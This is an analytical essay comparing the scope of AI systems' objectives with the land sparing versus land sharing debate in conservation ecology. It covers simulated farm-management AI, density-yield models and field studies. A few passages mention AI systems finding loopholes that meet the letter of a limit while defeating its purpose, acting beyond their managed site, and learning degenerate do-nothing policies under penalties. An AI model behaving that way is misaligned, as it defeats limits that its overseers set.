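# The scope of an AI system's objective: local performance, wider effects, and what land sparing and land sharing show

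## The choice of scope and the farming debate it resembles

Every AI system that makes decisions works towards an objective, which is whatever its developers or users built, trained or instructed it to achieve, together with any penalties and limits they attached. Objectives differ in scope, the set of places, people and effects they count. For example, a system managing a farm and told to raise the harvest would fertilise up to the field edge and drain the wet corner. If it were told to protect wildlife on the farm, it would keep the wet corner, let the hedges grow and spray less, and the harvest would probably fall. An instruction to protect wildlife across the region is harder to act on. The system might keep the wet corner, or it might crop the good fields heavily so that the hillside next to the forest can go back to trees. The right choice depends on what the neighbouring farms do and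 on who grows the grain that this farm stops growing.

Systems of this kind exist, mostly in simulation. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide when to irrigate and fertilise simulated crops. The default reward is the harvest minus the cost of inputs, but the prompt can instead set the goal as yield, careful water use or careful nutrient use. None of these goals covers effects outside the simulated field. On real land, *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making* (Walters, 2026) describes a University of Nebraska-Lincoln trial in which ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, ran a plot in a farm management competition. The plot's yield ranked in the top third, but it used irrigation water less efficiently than average and did not make the most money. This was one plot, researchers sometimes adjusted the advice, and people handled the grain sales, so the profit result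 is weak evidence about the model. Still, the plot did not do equally well on harvest, water and money, and those measures leave out any effect on birds.

A local objective counts only results on the system's own task or site. A landscape-level goal covers the whole area in which many managers make similar decisions. A constraint is a limit that the system must respect however much performance it loses, whereas a big enough gain can outweigh a penalty. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (Yao, 2026) uses both a constraint and a penalty in a simulated planner that reassigns land on the lake's western shore. The constraint bars the planner from putting new cropland or buildings next to water, and the penalty deducts points for the cropland and buildings already there.

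An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Externalities take several forms. Own-site effects are side effects inside the boundary that the system manages, such as the loss of skylarks from a field after heavy spraying. Run-off crosses the boundary in water, and a chemist can detect it in the stream. Displaced effects occur outside the boundary because other people respond, such as when the farm grows less wheat, the price rises a little, and someone on another continent ploughs a pasture. These displaced effects happen because a farm is an open system, which means it exchanges goods, people or information with places that the objective does not cover.

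### Why local optima need not add up

If the value of each site depended only on what happened there, the best plan for the whole would be the best plan for each site, laid side by side. Write the value of the whole as

V = v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂) + … + vₙ(aₙ) + S(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

where aᵢ is what the manager of site i does, vᵢ is the value that arises on that site alone, and S collects everything that depends on several sites at once. Managers who each maximise their own v are sure to maximise V only when S is zero or happens to pull the same way.

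S is rarely zero in farmland. *Stay by thy neighbor* (2008), which models markets in conservation credits, starts from the fact that one owner's land use changes the ecological value of neighboring land, so a market may put conservation in the wrong places.

Yao's planner has a scoring rule of just this shape, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. The planner divides land into cells 500 metres across. A cell of cropland is worth 0.29 by itself and a cell of trees 0.21. Neighbouring cells of the same kind also earn a clustering bonus, which for an isolated pair comes to the natural logarithm of 3 (about 1.1) times a weight of 4 for cropland or 1 for trees. Take two neighbouring cells away from water, both wooded, with nothing else on the map. They score about 1.5. Turn one into cropland and the score drops to 0.5, because the trees have lost their bonus and the crops have no neighbour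 to cluster with. Turn both and it rises to about 5.0. Neither manager, acting alone, has any reason to change, though changing together would more than triple the score. (Yao chose the weights, so nobody should conclude from this that Malawi needs more cropland.)

The full simulation failed in a more recognisable way when Yao removed the terms that connect the cells. Buildings were then the most valuable use of any single cell, so the planner spread them across the map, even though the rule against new building beside water still applied. When the terms were restored, built land clustered and trees returned to the shore. This fits the algebra, but the comparison is rough because the two versions also had different training settings and Yao describes the difference between the maps qualitatively.

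Even the fuller version leaves out some effects. The clustering score treats everything outside each five-kilometre patch as empty, and when the planner turns rangeland into crops, any cattle that grazed there are no longer counted. The score does not change if the owners of those cattle clear woodland in the next district.

### Land sparing and land sharing

Agriculture has had its own dispute about where such an account should stop. Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for his part in the high-yielding crops of the Green Revolution, held that high yields save wild land, because a world that grows more food per hectare needs fewer hectares. In a newspaper article, Borlaug (2002) wrote that with the crop and livestock yields of 1950, at least half of the world's 16 million square miles of forest, or about two billion hectares, would already have been converted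 to farmland. The economic model in *Green Revolution research saved an estimated 18 to 27 million hectares* supports the direction of this claim but gives a much smaller effect. It estimates that without the improvement of crop varieties since 1965, world crop area in 2004 would have been only 18 to 27 million hectares larger. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover different yield gains. The model also includes the responses of prices, land rents and trade to yields, which a simple division of harvest by yield leaves out.

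People's verdicts on Borlaug have tended to depend on the scale they considered. Mongabay's *Green revolutions have spared land in the past, but might not* (2014) quotes the economist Thomas Hertel on two schools of thought. Agricultural scientists took a global view and argued that better yields spare land. Ecologists and geographers mostly studied particular places, where better yields made farming more profitable, and argued that this sped up deforestation. Hertel sided with the global view and said much of the earlier work confused correlation with cause.

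The debate took its present form when Green, Cornell and colleagues (2005), in *Farming and the fate of wild nature*, contrasted "wildlife-friendly farming" with "land sparing" and offered a model for choosing between them. They found that the better choice depends on how much food people demand and how each species' numbers change as yields rise. They leaned towards high yields, based on sparse data. Later writers mostly call wildlife-friendly farming "land sharing".

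Land sparing means high-yield farming on less land, with the rest kept or restored as natural habitat. Land sharing means lower-yield, wildlife-friendly farming spread over more land. *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss* (Balmford, Bateman and colleagues, 2025) argues firmly for sparing but sets out the drawbacks of both. Using less fertiliser and pesticide, varying what farms grow and leaving field margins uncropped all help wildlife but typically cut yields, so farmers seldom do these things without a subsidy or a better price. Raising yields almost always leaves less wildlife on the farmed land itself. Advocates of sparing insist that it need not mean more chemicals, since growing several crops together can also raise yields. Most real landscapes lie somewhere between sparing and sharing, as Bosanquet (2024) points out in *What is the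 land sparing-sharing continuum*.

Borlaug's claim is separate from the case for land sparing, though the two are easily confused. Borlaug predicted that if yields rise, farmers will cultivate less land. Green and colleagues compared how many species persist under different arrangements of land that produce the same amount of food. Someone can accept the comparison and doubt the prediction. Ben Phalan's 2018 review of the field, whose abstract appears on the food-research platform TABLE, lists the "(ir)relevance of the Borlaug hypothesis" among the points in dispute.

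Land sparing as a policy therefore has two parts, which *The governance of land use strategies* describes as more intensive production zones and protected areas. Higher yields do not create the protected areas by themselves. Tom Finch, a conservation scientist at the bird charity RSPB, thinks high-yield farming is unlikely to spare land in practice without strong policies that link the two. Balmford and colleagues similarly distinguish "passive" sparing, which relies on markets alone, from "active" sparing, which ties higher yields directly to habitat, for instance through zoning or conditional payments.

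### How far the two debates correspond

Land sparing resembles a narrow objective combined with protection that someone else imposes elsewhere. The farm manager pursues yield, and a zoning law protects the forest. Land sharing resembles an objective that includes effects on the site itself, because the same manager is responsible for both the wheat and the skylarks on the same hectare.

| | Land sparing | Land sharing |
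|---|---|---|
| What the farm pursues | High yield | Yield and wildlife together |
| Nearest AI counterpart | A narrow objective, with protection imposed elsewhere | An objective that counts own-site effects |
| Who looks after habitat | Governments, reserves, funders | The farm, within its own boundary |
| Displaced effect that the farm's objective misses | Higher profits draw more land into farming | Other places make up the lost output |

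Neither objective, by itself, includes displaced effects. Balmford and colleagues put the typical loss of yield when a farm turns organic at 19 to 25 percent or more, so growing the same harvest would take roughly 23 to 33 percent more land. If buyers still want that harvest, much of the extra land will be somewhere else. A manager whose objective includes skylarks sees more skylarks on the farm but does not count the effects on that other land. High yields can also make farming profitable enough that someone clears the next valley, and a manager whose objective is to maximise yield does not count that clearing.

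Researchers who compare land sparing with land sharing hold total production constant across their scenarios, so that no scenario looks better just because it has moved food production elsewhere. This helps analysts compare the scenarios, but it doesn't give farmers a reason to care about effects beyond their own land.

Economists use "internalise" for making a decision-maker bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. On the farm, "internalising wider effects" could therefore mean counting the skylarks, or it could mean counting the pasture on another continent. A survey of the farm is enough to count the skylarks, but estimating the effect on the pasture requires a forecast of how people elsewhere will respond to a change in supply. The size of that response, which researchers express as leakage (the share of a local gain that displaced effects undo), varies from case to case. An AI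 system could take great care of its own site and still leave wildlife worse off overall.

The analogy between AI systems and land is weakest when it comes to planning, because land cannot look for loopholes in a reserve's rules or act beyond its own boundaries. Farmers can do both, which is part of why reserves need wardens. But an AI system can search through far more options than a farmer has time for, including options that satisfy the letter of a limit and defeat its purpose. If it has access to markets, messages or other software, it can also act well outside the site it manages. Protection elsewhere then has to hold against the system itself as well as the market pressures that ecologists already worry about.

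In training, an AI system may not learn the objective its designers wrote, a difficulty with no good parallel in farming. Gui and colleagues found that when the reward penalized the use of inputs, models that answered without reasoning first often ended up doing almost nothing, although this did not hold for every model they tried. Even with the heaviest weight on crops and buildings beside water, Yao's planner left some in place, while a simple rule that picked the best next move each time removed them all. Yao suspects that the planner could not tell where the water was, because the data it received left out the protected land types. Widening an objective achieves little if the system lacks data on what the new terms refer to.

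A developer can sometimes change an AI system's objective with a sentence, whereas turning a shared landscape into a spared one means moving hedges, tenants and forests. When Gui and colleagues trained a reasoning model on yield alone and then prompted it to pursue profit, careful water use or careful nutrient use, it did better on all of them than the same model before training. Training on several objectives added at most 0.67 to scores of 3.9 to 6.2, on a scale where 0 is doing nothing and 1 is a scripted schedule drawn from agronomic guidance. But these goals all concern one simulated field, and redirecting a model from yield to water is a much smaller step than asking it to account for land it has never observed.

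### Three positions on AI objectives

The farming debate has two opposing positions, but for AI it is more useful to distinguish three, because a limit on a system can be part of its objective or imposed from outside the system.

One position is to keep the objective narrow and attach constraints. The farm system maximises the harvest but never draws more than a set amount of water or ploughs within ten metres of the stream. People can check each limit separately. The worry is that the limits may not prevent harms they don't cover. Yao's planner is a small example, because it sprawled even though it still had its waterside rule.

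Another option is to widen the objective so that it counts effects on others: the skylarks, the stream and, in the most ambitious version, the pasture overseas. This removes the need to foresee every harm and prohibit it separately, but someone has to decide how much wheat a skylark is worth, and the system has to predict effects far from anything it observes. A system whose objective covers the whole region also has a reason to act on the whole region, including on neighbours who never agreed to let it manage anything.

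The remaining position is to keep the system's objective narrow and put the wider goal in rules outside it, such as water quotas, zoning, liability and prices. This approach most closely resembles active land sparing. A quota applies to every farm on the river, whether a person or a machine runs it, while a water limit in one system's instructions applies to only one farm. The broader reach helps when many farms together cause harm but no single farm causes much of it. However, this approach depends on institutions that can write and enforce the rules, and a quota that ends at a national border doesn't limit how much water farms use on the other side.

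## The case for land sparing

The case for land sparing starts from a short calculation that Green and colleagues published in 2005. It gives how large a population of one species a region would hold if its farms had to produce a set amount of food. Ecologists have since spent two decades counting birds, trees and beetles to find the values to use in it.

### The density-yield model

Take a region of area 1 whose farms must produce an amount of food P. Farmed land yields y per unit of area, so farms occupy a share P/y of the region and natural habitat covers the rest. A species lives at density f(0) in natural habitat and at density f(y) on land farmed at yield y. The graph of f against y is the species' density-yield curve. Adding up the animals on farmland and in habitat gives the regional population:

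N = (P/y) × f(y) + (1 − P/y) × f(0)

which rearranges to

N = f(0) − P × (f(0) − f(y)) / y

The last part, (f(0) − f(y)) / y, is the loss per tonne, meaning the number of animals a hectare loses when it becomes farmland, divided by the tonnes it then produces. P and f(0) stay the same whatever the farms do, so the best yield for the species is the one with the smallest loss per tonne. Yields cannot go below P, because at P farms already fill the whole region. Farming everywhere at yield P is the extreme of land sharing, and farming as little land as possible at the highest yield it can sustain is the extreme of land sparing.

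On the graph, the loss per tonne is the steepness of a straight line from the natural-habitat density down to a point on the curve. If the curve falls steeply at low yields and then flattens out (a convex curve), the line gets shallower the further along the curve it lands, so the highest yield gives the smallest loss per tonne. Even light farming does most of the damage, so the region may as well get as much food as possible from each hectare it farms. If the curve stays high and falls only at high yields (a concave curve), light farming barely harms the species, and the lowest yield gives the smallest loss per tonne. If the curve is a straight line, every yield leaves the same population.

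Desquilbet, Dorin and Couvet describe these shapes with one formula in *Land sharing vs land sparing to conserve biodiversity*. They set the yield of intensive farming and the biodiversity of wild land both at 1, and write biodiversity at yield y as f(y) = 1 − y^α. The loss per unit of food is then y^(α−1), which shrinks as yields rise if α is below 1 and grows if α is above 1. With α = 0.5, land farmed at a quarter of the intensive yield loses half its biodiversity, and each tonne of food grown there causes twice as much loss as a tonne from intensive fields. With α = 2, each tonne grown there causes a quarter as much loss as a tonne from intensive fields.

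S-shaped curves don't fit that formula. If the curve drops, levels off and then drops again, an intermediate yield can be best. Say the region needs 2 tonnes per hectare, averaged over its whole area, and a species has density 100 in natural habitat, 60 at 2 tonnes per hectare, 55 at 5 tonnes and 5 at 8 tonnes. Its population is 60 if farms yield 2 tonnes, 82 if they yield 5 and about 76 if they yield 8. But if the curve stays high, falls steeply and then levels off, an intermediate yield can be the worst choice. Densities of 95, 20 and 10 at the same three yields give populations of 95, 68 and 77.5.

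Two species live in that same region, where the best land management can produce 8 tonnes per hectare. Under sharing, farms cover the whole region and yield 2 tonnes per hectare. Under sparing, they cover a quarter of it and yield 8 tonnes per hectare.

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Density in natural habitat | 100 | 100 |
| Density at 2 t/ha | 30 | 90 |
| Density at 8 t/ha | 5 | 10 |
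| Loss per tonne at 2 t/ha | 35 | 5 |
| Loss per tonne at 8 t/ha | 11.9 | 11.25 |
| Population under sharing | 30 | 90 |
| Population under sparing | 76.25 | 77.5 |

Species A does far better under sparing, while species B does only somewhat better under sharing, and this imbalance has a general cause. Sparing leaves three quarters of the region natural, so any species that lives in natural habitat keeps at least 75 percent of its original population, however badly it copes with farms. Sharing guarantees no such minimum, and a species that cannot live on farmland would disappear. The minimum under sparing can be calculated without knowing a species' curve, which is useful because surveys tend to miss the rarest species. It falls as demand rises (at 6 tonnes per hectare it would be 25 percent), and it doesn't protect species that don't use natural habitat.

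Demand also matters because high demand rules out low-yield farming. If the region needs 4 tonnes per hectare, farming it all at 2 tonnes won't produce enough. Suppose species B has density 50 at 4 tonnes. Sharing now leaves a population of 50 and sparing half the land leaves 55, so sparing is better for a species that did better under sharing when demand was lower. If demand falls, lower yields become possible again, but for a species with a convex curve they cause an even higher loss per tonne. This is why *Using the natural capital framework to integrate biodiversity* can hold that sparing would still beat sharing if people in rich countries changed their diets and total demand dropped.

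### What the field studies found

Fieldwork can show whether real species look more like A or like B. Phalan and colleagues (2011) were the first to collect the full set of data, in southwest Ghana and northern India. They counted birds and trees and measured yields across many kinds of farming, with natural habitat as the zero-yield end of the scale (Balmford 2021, *Concentrating vs. spreading our footprint*). They fitted a separate curve for each of 167 bird and 220 tree species in Ghana, and 174 bird and 40 tree species in India. They then used the curves to estimate populations in simulated landscapes that all grew the amount of food projected for 2050.

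Most species in both countries were losers, meaning their populations are smaller with farming than without it, and most losers had convex curves. In the 2050 scenarios, most species declined from their 2007 numbers under every strategy, but they declined least under extreme sparing. The advantage was larger for species with small global ranges, which are often the ones that most worry conservationists. The advantage remained when the researchers assumed that food production would fall below its current level, and the results were broadly similar when they measured yield as profit instead of calories.

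Phalan (2018), in *What Have We Learned from the Land Sparing-sharing Model?*, offers an ecological explanation. Most species are fairly specialised and rare, and even a modest change, such as clearing the undergrowth to plant coffee or cocoa under the trees, can remove what they live on. The chocolate-backed kingfisher is a typical case. Even the most complex agroforests, where farmers grow crops among trees, are a poor substitute for its native forest.

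The first two regions had tropical or once-forested land and could have been a special case, so researchers later studied regions that differed in ways that might matter. Green (2016), in *Would land sharing or land sparing allow more wild species to survive?*, lists some of the differences. Kazakhstan and the South American pampas are grassland. Poland and the Yucatán in Mexico differ from the first two regions in how long and how intensively people have farmed them. Several of the new regions also lost many of their large animals at the end of the last ice age. The results were still much the same: most species were losers, and most losers did best under sparing.

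In *Conserving the Birds of Uganda’s Banana-Coffee Arc* (2013), more of the species harmed by farming had larger populations under land sparing than under land sharing. This was true at every level of food production, and sparing's advantage grew as production rose. Sharing was better for most of the species that benefit from farming, also at every level. Sparing did better overall because farming harmed more species than it helped.

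Balmford pooled the studies that had used the basic method. Of 1,591 species, 77 percent were losers, and 84 percent of the losers, or about 65 percent of all the species, would have their largest populations under extreme sparing. Once studies that adapted the method are included, the review covers more than 2,500 species of plants, insects and vertebrates on five continents, and its conclusion is the same. Setting the winners aside is defensible if the aim is to prevent extinctions, since farming isn't what threatens them. It would be less defensible if the main aim were for people to enjoy farmland birds such as skylarks.

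One of the adapted studies surveyed 318 species of birds and 28 of dung beetles across forest and cattle pasture in the Colombian Andes. It estimated how likely each species was to occupy a site and used this as a stand-in for abundance. Sparing again did better, except where the wildlife-friendly pasture was next to continuous forest. The exception suggests a problem with counting animals on farms. Some birds in a lightly farmed valley may have hatched in the forest above it and may not be raising enough young to replace themselves. A survey would count them in favour of sharing, even though the population depends on the forest. Balmford thinks this bias makes farmland look better than it is, but few studies have the data on movement and breeding needed to measure it.

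Many other studies have reached mixed conclusions or favoured sharing. Balmford and colleagues reply that, for a valid comparison, researchers must measure the abundance of many individual species at matched sites ranging from natural habitat to high-yield farms. They must also measure the yield at each site, so that they can compare landscapes producing the same amount of food. By Balmford and colleagues' count, every study that meets these requirements favours sparing.

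The best evidence that the requirements don't predetermine the answer comes from analyzing the same data with and without the first requirement. When researchers reduced the bird data from Ghana, and the bird, beetle and tree data from Mexico, to a count of species present, the results appeared to support sharing. Yet sharing would have wiped out local specialists and let widespread generalists replace them. A species count can't detect that replacement, or a 99 percent decline in a species that still survives, so there is good reason for the first requirement. There is also good reason to include natural habitat, because a comparison confined to farms misses every species that lives only in the forest.

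The evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers. *Why a nuanced, pragmatic focus on yields is essential* (Balmford, Bateman and colleagues, 2025) lists nine field studies behind its figure of roughly 2,000 species, and Balmford co-authored seven of them. The Colombian study is one of the other two, so its agreement is stronger evidence than its number of species would suggest.

A density-yield curve also depends on the farming method. *India’s agroecology programme, ‘Zero Budget Natural Farming’, delivers biodiversity and economic benefits* compares farms that use agrichemicals with farms in a government-backed natural farming programme. As yields rose, insect-eating, fruit-eating and omnivorous birds became significantly scarcer on the agrichemical farms, but no group of birds did on the natural farms. Such a method could help sparing as much as sharing, because a higher density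 of birds at a given yield means fewer birds are lost per tonne of food.

### The 2025 review

Balmford and colleagues set out the current case in a January 2025 article in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, which places the species evidence within a larger argument about food. Farming already takes up about half of all habitable land. If current trends continued, sub-Saharan Africa might clear an area half the size of the continental United States for new cropland between 2010 and 2060. Balmford and colleagues consider eating less meat and wasting less food essential but nowhere near enough, because in several global models even bold changes in diet and waste would not by themselves do much to curb the spread of farmland. They therefore turn to higher yields.

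The review reports results for almost 2,000 species whose densities researchers have estimated across the full range of yields. Most of them would do better under sparing than under sharing or anything in between. Studies have also found sparing better for the carbon held in vegetation, for water quality and for outdoor recreation. As with species A, the carbon stored above ground in Ghana, Mexico and Poland falls steeply with the first step from natural vegetation to farmland, so a region keeps more of it by confining its farms to a smaller area.

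The review also criticizes governments that pay farmers to produce less intensively. Balmford and colleagues estimate that, tonne for tonne, the food Britain imports contributes about 2.1 times as much to extinctions as the food it grows. For wheat the ratio is only 1.1, so the damage depends heavily on which crop the imports replace. Still, a British farm that accepts lower yields to help its birds may protect common farmland species at home but harm rarer forest species abroad.

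Balmford and colleagues say that many current intensive farming practices are harmful and need to change, so the case for land sparing does not defend intensive farming as it is now. They point to cases where yields rose while pollution fell. In China, advisers gave 21 million smallholders locally tailored guidance on what to plant and when to apply fertiliser and other inputs. Over ten years, yields of maize, rice and wheat rose by more than 10 percent on average, and losses of reactive nitrogen fell by about 16 percent. Other cases involve a trade-off. Across 74 British pig farming systems, those that needed less land per tonne of meat tended to use more antimicrobial drugs, though the researchers hoped to find exceptional farms that did well on both.

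The review also calls for active sparing, which ties yield gains to habitat protection. Balmford and colleagues think that yield gains usually spare some land even without this tie. They also think that sparing would keep its advantage in Ghana and India unless rebound, the extra farming that higher yields encourage, cancelled more than about 70 percent of the potential land saving. In their later reply to critics, they add that the protection must be legally enforceable and involve local communities. In *Beyond yields*, those critics, Beillouin, Jones and colleagues (2025), doubt that managing farmland for yield alone can halt the decline of wildlife.

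### The assumptions that carry the result

If the result holds, it matters beyond farming, because it means that a manager who pursues only yield on one site can serve a landscape-level goal better than one who pursues that goal on every hectare. The fields can specialise in yield and don't need skylarks, because other land has them. This conclusion depends on three assumptions.

The first is that total production is fixed. Balmford calls this rule the MacKay Principle, after the physicist David MacKay, who insisted on it for energy plans. It keeps the comparison fair, and it also means that each extra tonne grown on one field is a tonne that other fields don't have to grow, whether or not the farmer cares about the forest.

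How much this matters varies between species. Suppose species C has a density of 100 in natural habitat, 75 at 2 tonnes per hectare and 5 at 8 tonnes. Its population is 75 under sharing and 76.25 under sparing. If high-yield farming made food cheaper and people bought a little over 5 percent more of it, the extra fields would erase the difference. For species A, output would have to almost triple to do the same. Desquilbet and colleagues find this effect more generally in a model where supply and demand set prices. Because intensive farming produces food more cheaply in their model, people consume more of it, and low-yield farming turns out better for biodiversity except where the curve is strongly convex. Curves measured in the field often are convex, but the published summaries sort them by which strategy wins, so they don't show how many species resemble A and how many resemble C. The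 extra output also has value, since consumers in the same model pay more and get less under low-yield farming.

When a study of one region fixes production, it also treats food that the region doesn't grow as if growing it elsewhere would do the same amount of harm, a simplification Phalan acknowledges. The model understates the case for high yields at home if the food would instead come from forest with more wildlife, and overstates it if the food would come from land with little wildlife left.

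The model usually treats all land in the region as equally productive, but specialisation helps most where sites differ, as they do in England. The University of Cambridge's *Concentrate farming to leave room for species and carbon* reports an estimate that the least productive third of England's farmland grows just 15 percent of the country's agricultural output. The other two thirds could replace that output by raising yields by about 18 percent, rather than the 50 percent they would need if all the land were equally productive.

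The next assumption, which the simulated landscapes take for granted, is that spared land stays wild. This is the assumption a yield-seeking manager does least to secure. William Laurance, a tropical ecologist who broadly agreed with the 2011 findings, said in Mongabay's *Controversial study finds intensive farming partnered with strict protected areas is best* (2011) that many protected areas in the tropics suffer encroachment. Desquilbet and colleagues find that zoning land for conservation gives farmers an incentive to encroach on it, and that this incentive is stronger when farming is intensive, because each hectare they take is worth more.

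Spared land can also survive but be poor habitat. In the worked example, its quality could fall to 38 percent of the natural level before species A did as badly as under sharing, but for species C a loss of 2 percent would be enough. Researchers have rerun the field studies with spared habitat that is fragmented, damaged along its edges or poorer than the natural sites they surveyed, and Balmford reports that sparing still did better except in unusual circumstances. Restoration can work quickly in some places. Four square kilometres near Lakenheath in eastern England were carrot fields in 1995 and are now a wetland with the first cranes to breed in the Fens in over 300 years. This one well-chosen example is weak evidence, however, about the prospects for restoring tropical forest.

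Balmford puts the smallest useful patch of spared land at 1 to 10 square kilometres (100 to 1,000 hectares), which is more than many farms have in total. A smallholder who raises yields and leaves a corner uncropped hasn't created such a patch. Someone has to arrange for the spare corners to be next to each other, and a local objective doesn't include that coordination. Green, who helped invent the model, told a conference in 2016 that the benefits of sparing were as yet "only theoretical", because the policies needed to realise them still required testing. The Benin, Philippine and Amazonian schemes that Balmford and colleagues cite suggest that some such policies can slow deforestation, but slower deforestation doesn't show whether thousands of species recover as the curves predict.

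The remaining assumption concerns f(0), the density in natural habitat, which depends on what someone decides counts as natural. Consider a grassland bird with density 50 on land farmed at 2 tonnes per hectare and 5 at 8 tonnes. If the reference habitat is closed forest, where the bird doesn't live, its population is 50 under sharing and about 1 under sparing. If the reference is open steppe, where its density is 80, sparing gives 61 and becomes the better option, even though the farms are the same. The choice of reference habitat defines the wider goal, and someone has to make that choice before specialised farms can serve the goal.

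In Ghana the choice is fairly easy, since the forest is still there to survey. It is harder in Europe, where people long ago suppressed most of the fires, floods and herds of large animals that once kept land open. Light grazing now keeps some land open, and a number of species depend on it. Their density-yield curves are humped, peaking at yields too low to feed the region. Researchers in eastern Poland therefore tested landscapes that combined natural habitat, high-yield farms and a separate area of very low-yield farming. The extra area helped the species with humped curves, though plain sparing left slightly fewer bird and sedge species in decline overall, and sharing did worst for every group. Studies of birds in two English landscapes also found that a similar mix came close to the best available result. But to make room for the low-yield land, the best of these plans require most of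 the remaining farmland to yield substantially more than it does today.

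## The case for land sharing and mixed landscapes

The density-yield model assumes that a species' density in natural habitat, f(0), is the same whether the neighbouring field is a sprayed monoculture or coffee growing under trees. Ecologists who defend land sharing think that f(0) depends on how the neighbouring land is farmed, and that a short survey can miss this because the losses happen slowly.

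### Farmland between the reserves

The University Record, a University of Michigan newspaper, explains the argument of the ecologists Ivette Perfecto and John Vandermeer by comparing the remaining patches of tropical forest to islands and the farmland between them, which ecologists call the matrix, to the ocean. Plants and animals can cross some kinds of farmland more easily than others. The most species can cross small family farms that use agroecological methods, which rely more on ecological processes than on bought chemicals, because these farms are the most like natural forest. In *Separation or integration of biodiversity conservation*, Perfecto and Vandermeer (2012) call the idea that intensifying agriculture protects forests a "fallacy".

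Crossing matters because species die out locally all the time, even in unbroken habitat, and survive over a region only if migrants refill the gaps. A model that the ecologist Richard Levins published in 1969 gives the arithmetic. Suppose a species occupies a share p of many forest patches. Each year it dies out in a fraction e of the patches it occupies, and migrants colonise empty patches at a rate c times p. The share then settles at

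p* = 1 − e/c

With e at 0.02 and c at 0.05, the species ends up in 60 percent of the patches. If farmers clear the trees and hedges between patches and c falls to 0.025, it ends up in 20 percent. If c falls below 0.02, it eventually disappears everywhere, even though the patches themselves are intact. A survey a year after the clearing would still find it in almost 60 percent. Ecologists call such delayed losses extinction debt, and *Food sovereignty*, a paper on Latin America, uses the idea to warn against judging a farming system by a single survey of its species.

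Kremen (2015), in *Reframing the land-sparing/land-sharing debate for biodiversity conservation*, uses this to criticise the field studies that favour sparing. Those studies lasted one to four years, mostly one. But in completely isolated fragments of more than 1,000 hectares, half the species take over 300 years to die out, and in fragments of more than 10,000 hectares they take about 800 years. Some species that seem to do best under sparing "may already be committed to extinction" in the habitat where researchers counted them.

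Direct evidence from farmland is limited compared with the theory. Kremen cites a three-year study of insect-eating birds in which the type of land around a patch explained local extinctions better than the patch's size or isolation did. But that study compared farmland and forest with suburbs and mines, so it is of little use for comparing gentle farming with intensive farming. A more relevant study, in intensively farmed parts of California, found that hedgerows helped bee species, especially specialised ones, to colonise and persist. In Borneo, however, a gap of little more than 80 metres without forest may be enough to stop forest birds, and Kremen accepts that land sharing might not help them.

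Intensive farms can also change neighbouring forest. *Agricultural Intensification Exacerbates Spillover Effects on Soil Biogeochemistry in Adjacent Forest Remnants* finds that more intensive farming worsens the chemical changes in that forest's soil.

None of this justifies extreme land sharing, which leaves forest specialists with nowhere to live. Kremen calls the extremes of both sharing and sparing undesirable and proposes a "both-and" approach, with large protected areas surrounded by farmland that wildlife can use or cross. El Salvador, for example, has so little forest left that its carnivores need both protection for all of it and better farmland in between. Kremen and Merenlender (2018), in *Landscapes that work for biodiversity and people*, extend the proposal to all "working lands", meaning farms, managed forests and rangelands. They also want more protected land, but warn that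 parks will keep losing species if the land around them is inhospitable, and that migratory species spend part of their lives outside parks.

### What farms get from wildlife

The model also leaves out the effect of wildlife on yields, since it assumes a farmer can choose a yield of 2 or 8 tonnes regardless of what lives on the land. Bees pollinate crops, wasps attack pests and soil organisms keep the ground fertile, and a farmer who loses them has to buy substitutes or accept smaller harvests. Fischer, Abson and colleagues (2014), in *Land Sparing Versus Land Sharing*, therefore object to treating production and biodiversity as two separate goods to be traded off. Grass (2019) finds that researchers on both sides have made surprisingly little effort to include these services.

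Cocoa is a good case for land sharing. According to *Shade Tree Diversity, Cocoa Pest Damage, Yield Compensating Inputs*, West African plantations with many kinds of shade tree allow the wasps that control cocoa pests to move between patches, and smallholders who used more inputs did not necessarily earn more. Kremen describes an Indonesian study in which the diversity of eight out of nine groups of organisms was not correlated with cocoa yields, so farmers there could apparently keep more wildlife without growing less cocoa. But the study did not include natural forest, so it can't show how much wildlife disappeared when the forest became cocoa. An earlier Indonesian study found similar overall diversity in near-natural forest and in cocoa grown under trees, but only about 40 percent of the forest-dependent species lived among the cocoa. Its researchers thought this result supported sharing,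 while later reviewers took it as evidence for sparing.

Kremen and Merenlender give two further examples in the Breakthrough Institute's *The important complementary role of working landscapes for protected area effectiveness*, a reply to a critic. One is silvopasture, in which ranchers plant fodder shrubs and trees among the grass. The system they describe cut the land needed per tonne of meat by 92 percent and had more bird and ant species than grass-only pasture. Because it produces more meat per hectare, an advocate of land sparing would welcome this result just as much.

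The other example involves a trade-off. Some farmers in the American Midwest turned 10 percent of their cropland into strips of native prairie. The number of bird and pollinator species doubled and run-off fell by 37 percent, while the harvest fell only by the amount the converted land would have produced. This is a small loss for the farmers and a gain for the river, leaving aside any effects of growing the lost crops elsewhere.

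### Food that reaches people

A bigger harvest may also fail to feed the people who are hungry. Vandermeer and Perfecto (2007) argue that the world already produces more food than it consumes and that people usually go hungry because they can't afford the food available. Fischer and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to three different aims: food production, which is the amount of food produced; food security, which means that everyone has access to enough suitable food at all times; and food sovereignty, which is people's right to decide their own food and farming policies. More production can work against food security because it lowers prices, which helps poor people who buy food but can cut the incomes and wages of poor people who grow it.

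Yield is an incomplete measure for farmers too. In *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) cites the suggestion that profit may be more comprehensive, because a higher yield doesn't always bring in more money.

AFSA (2026), an alliance that campaigns for food sovereignty in Africa, reports figures from thirteen countries where Green Revolution programmes concentrated their work. Maize yields rose by 40 percent, the area under maize rose by 71 percent, and the number of chronically undernourished people rose from 94.6 million to 149.6 million. These figures give good reason to doubt that yield gains end hunger by themselves, but little reason to blame the yield gains, since the number of undernourished people rose almost as fast across sub-Saharan Africa as a whole. It is also unclear from the maize figures whether higher yields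 spared land. Together they imply a harvest about 2.4 times as large, which would have taken 139 percent more land at the old yields, but farmers might not have grown that much maize without the yield gains.

### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

Several of these arguments were answered directly in August 2025, when the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* published a critique by Beillouin and colleagues of the January article by Balmford and colleagues, along with a reply.

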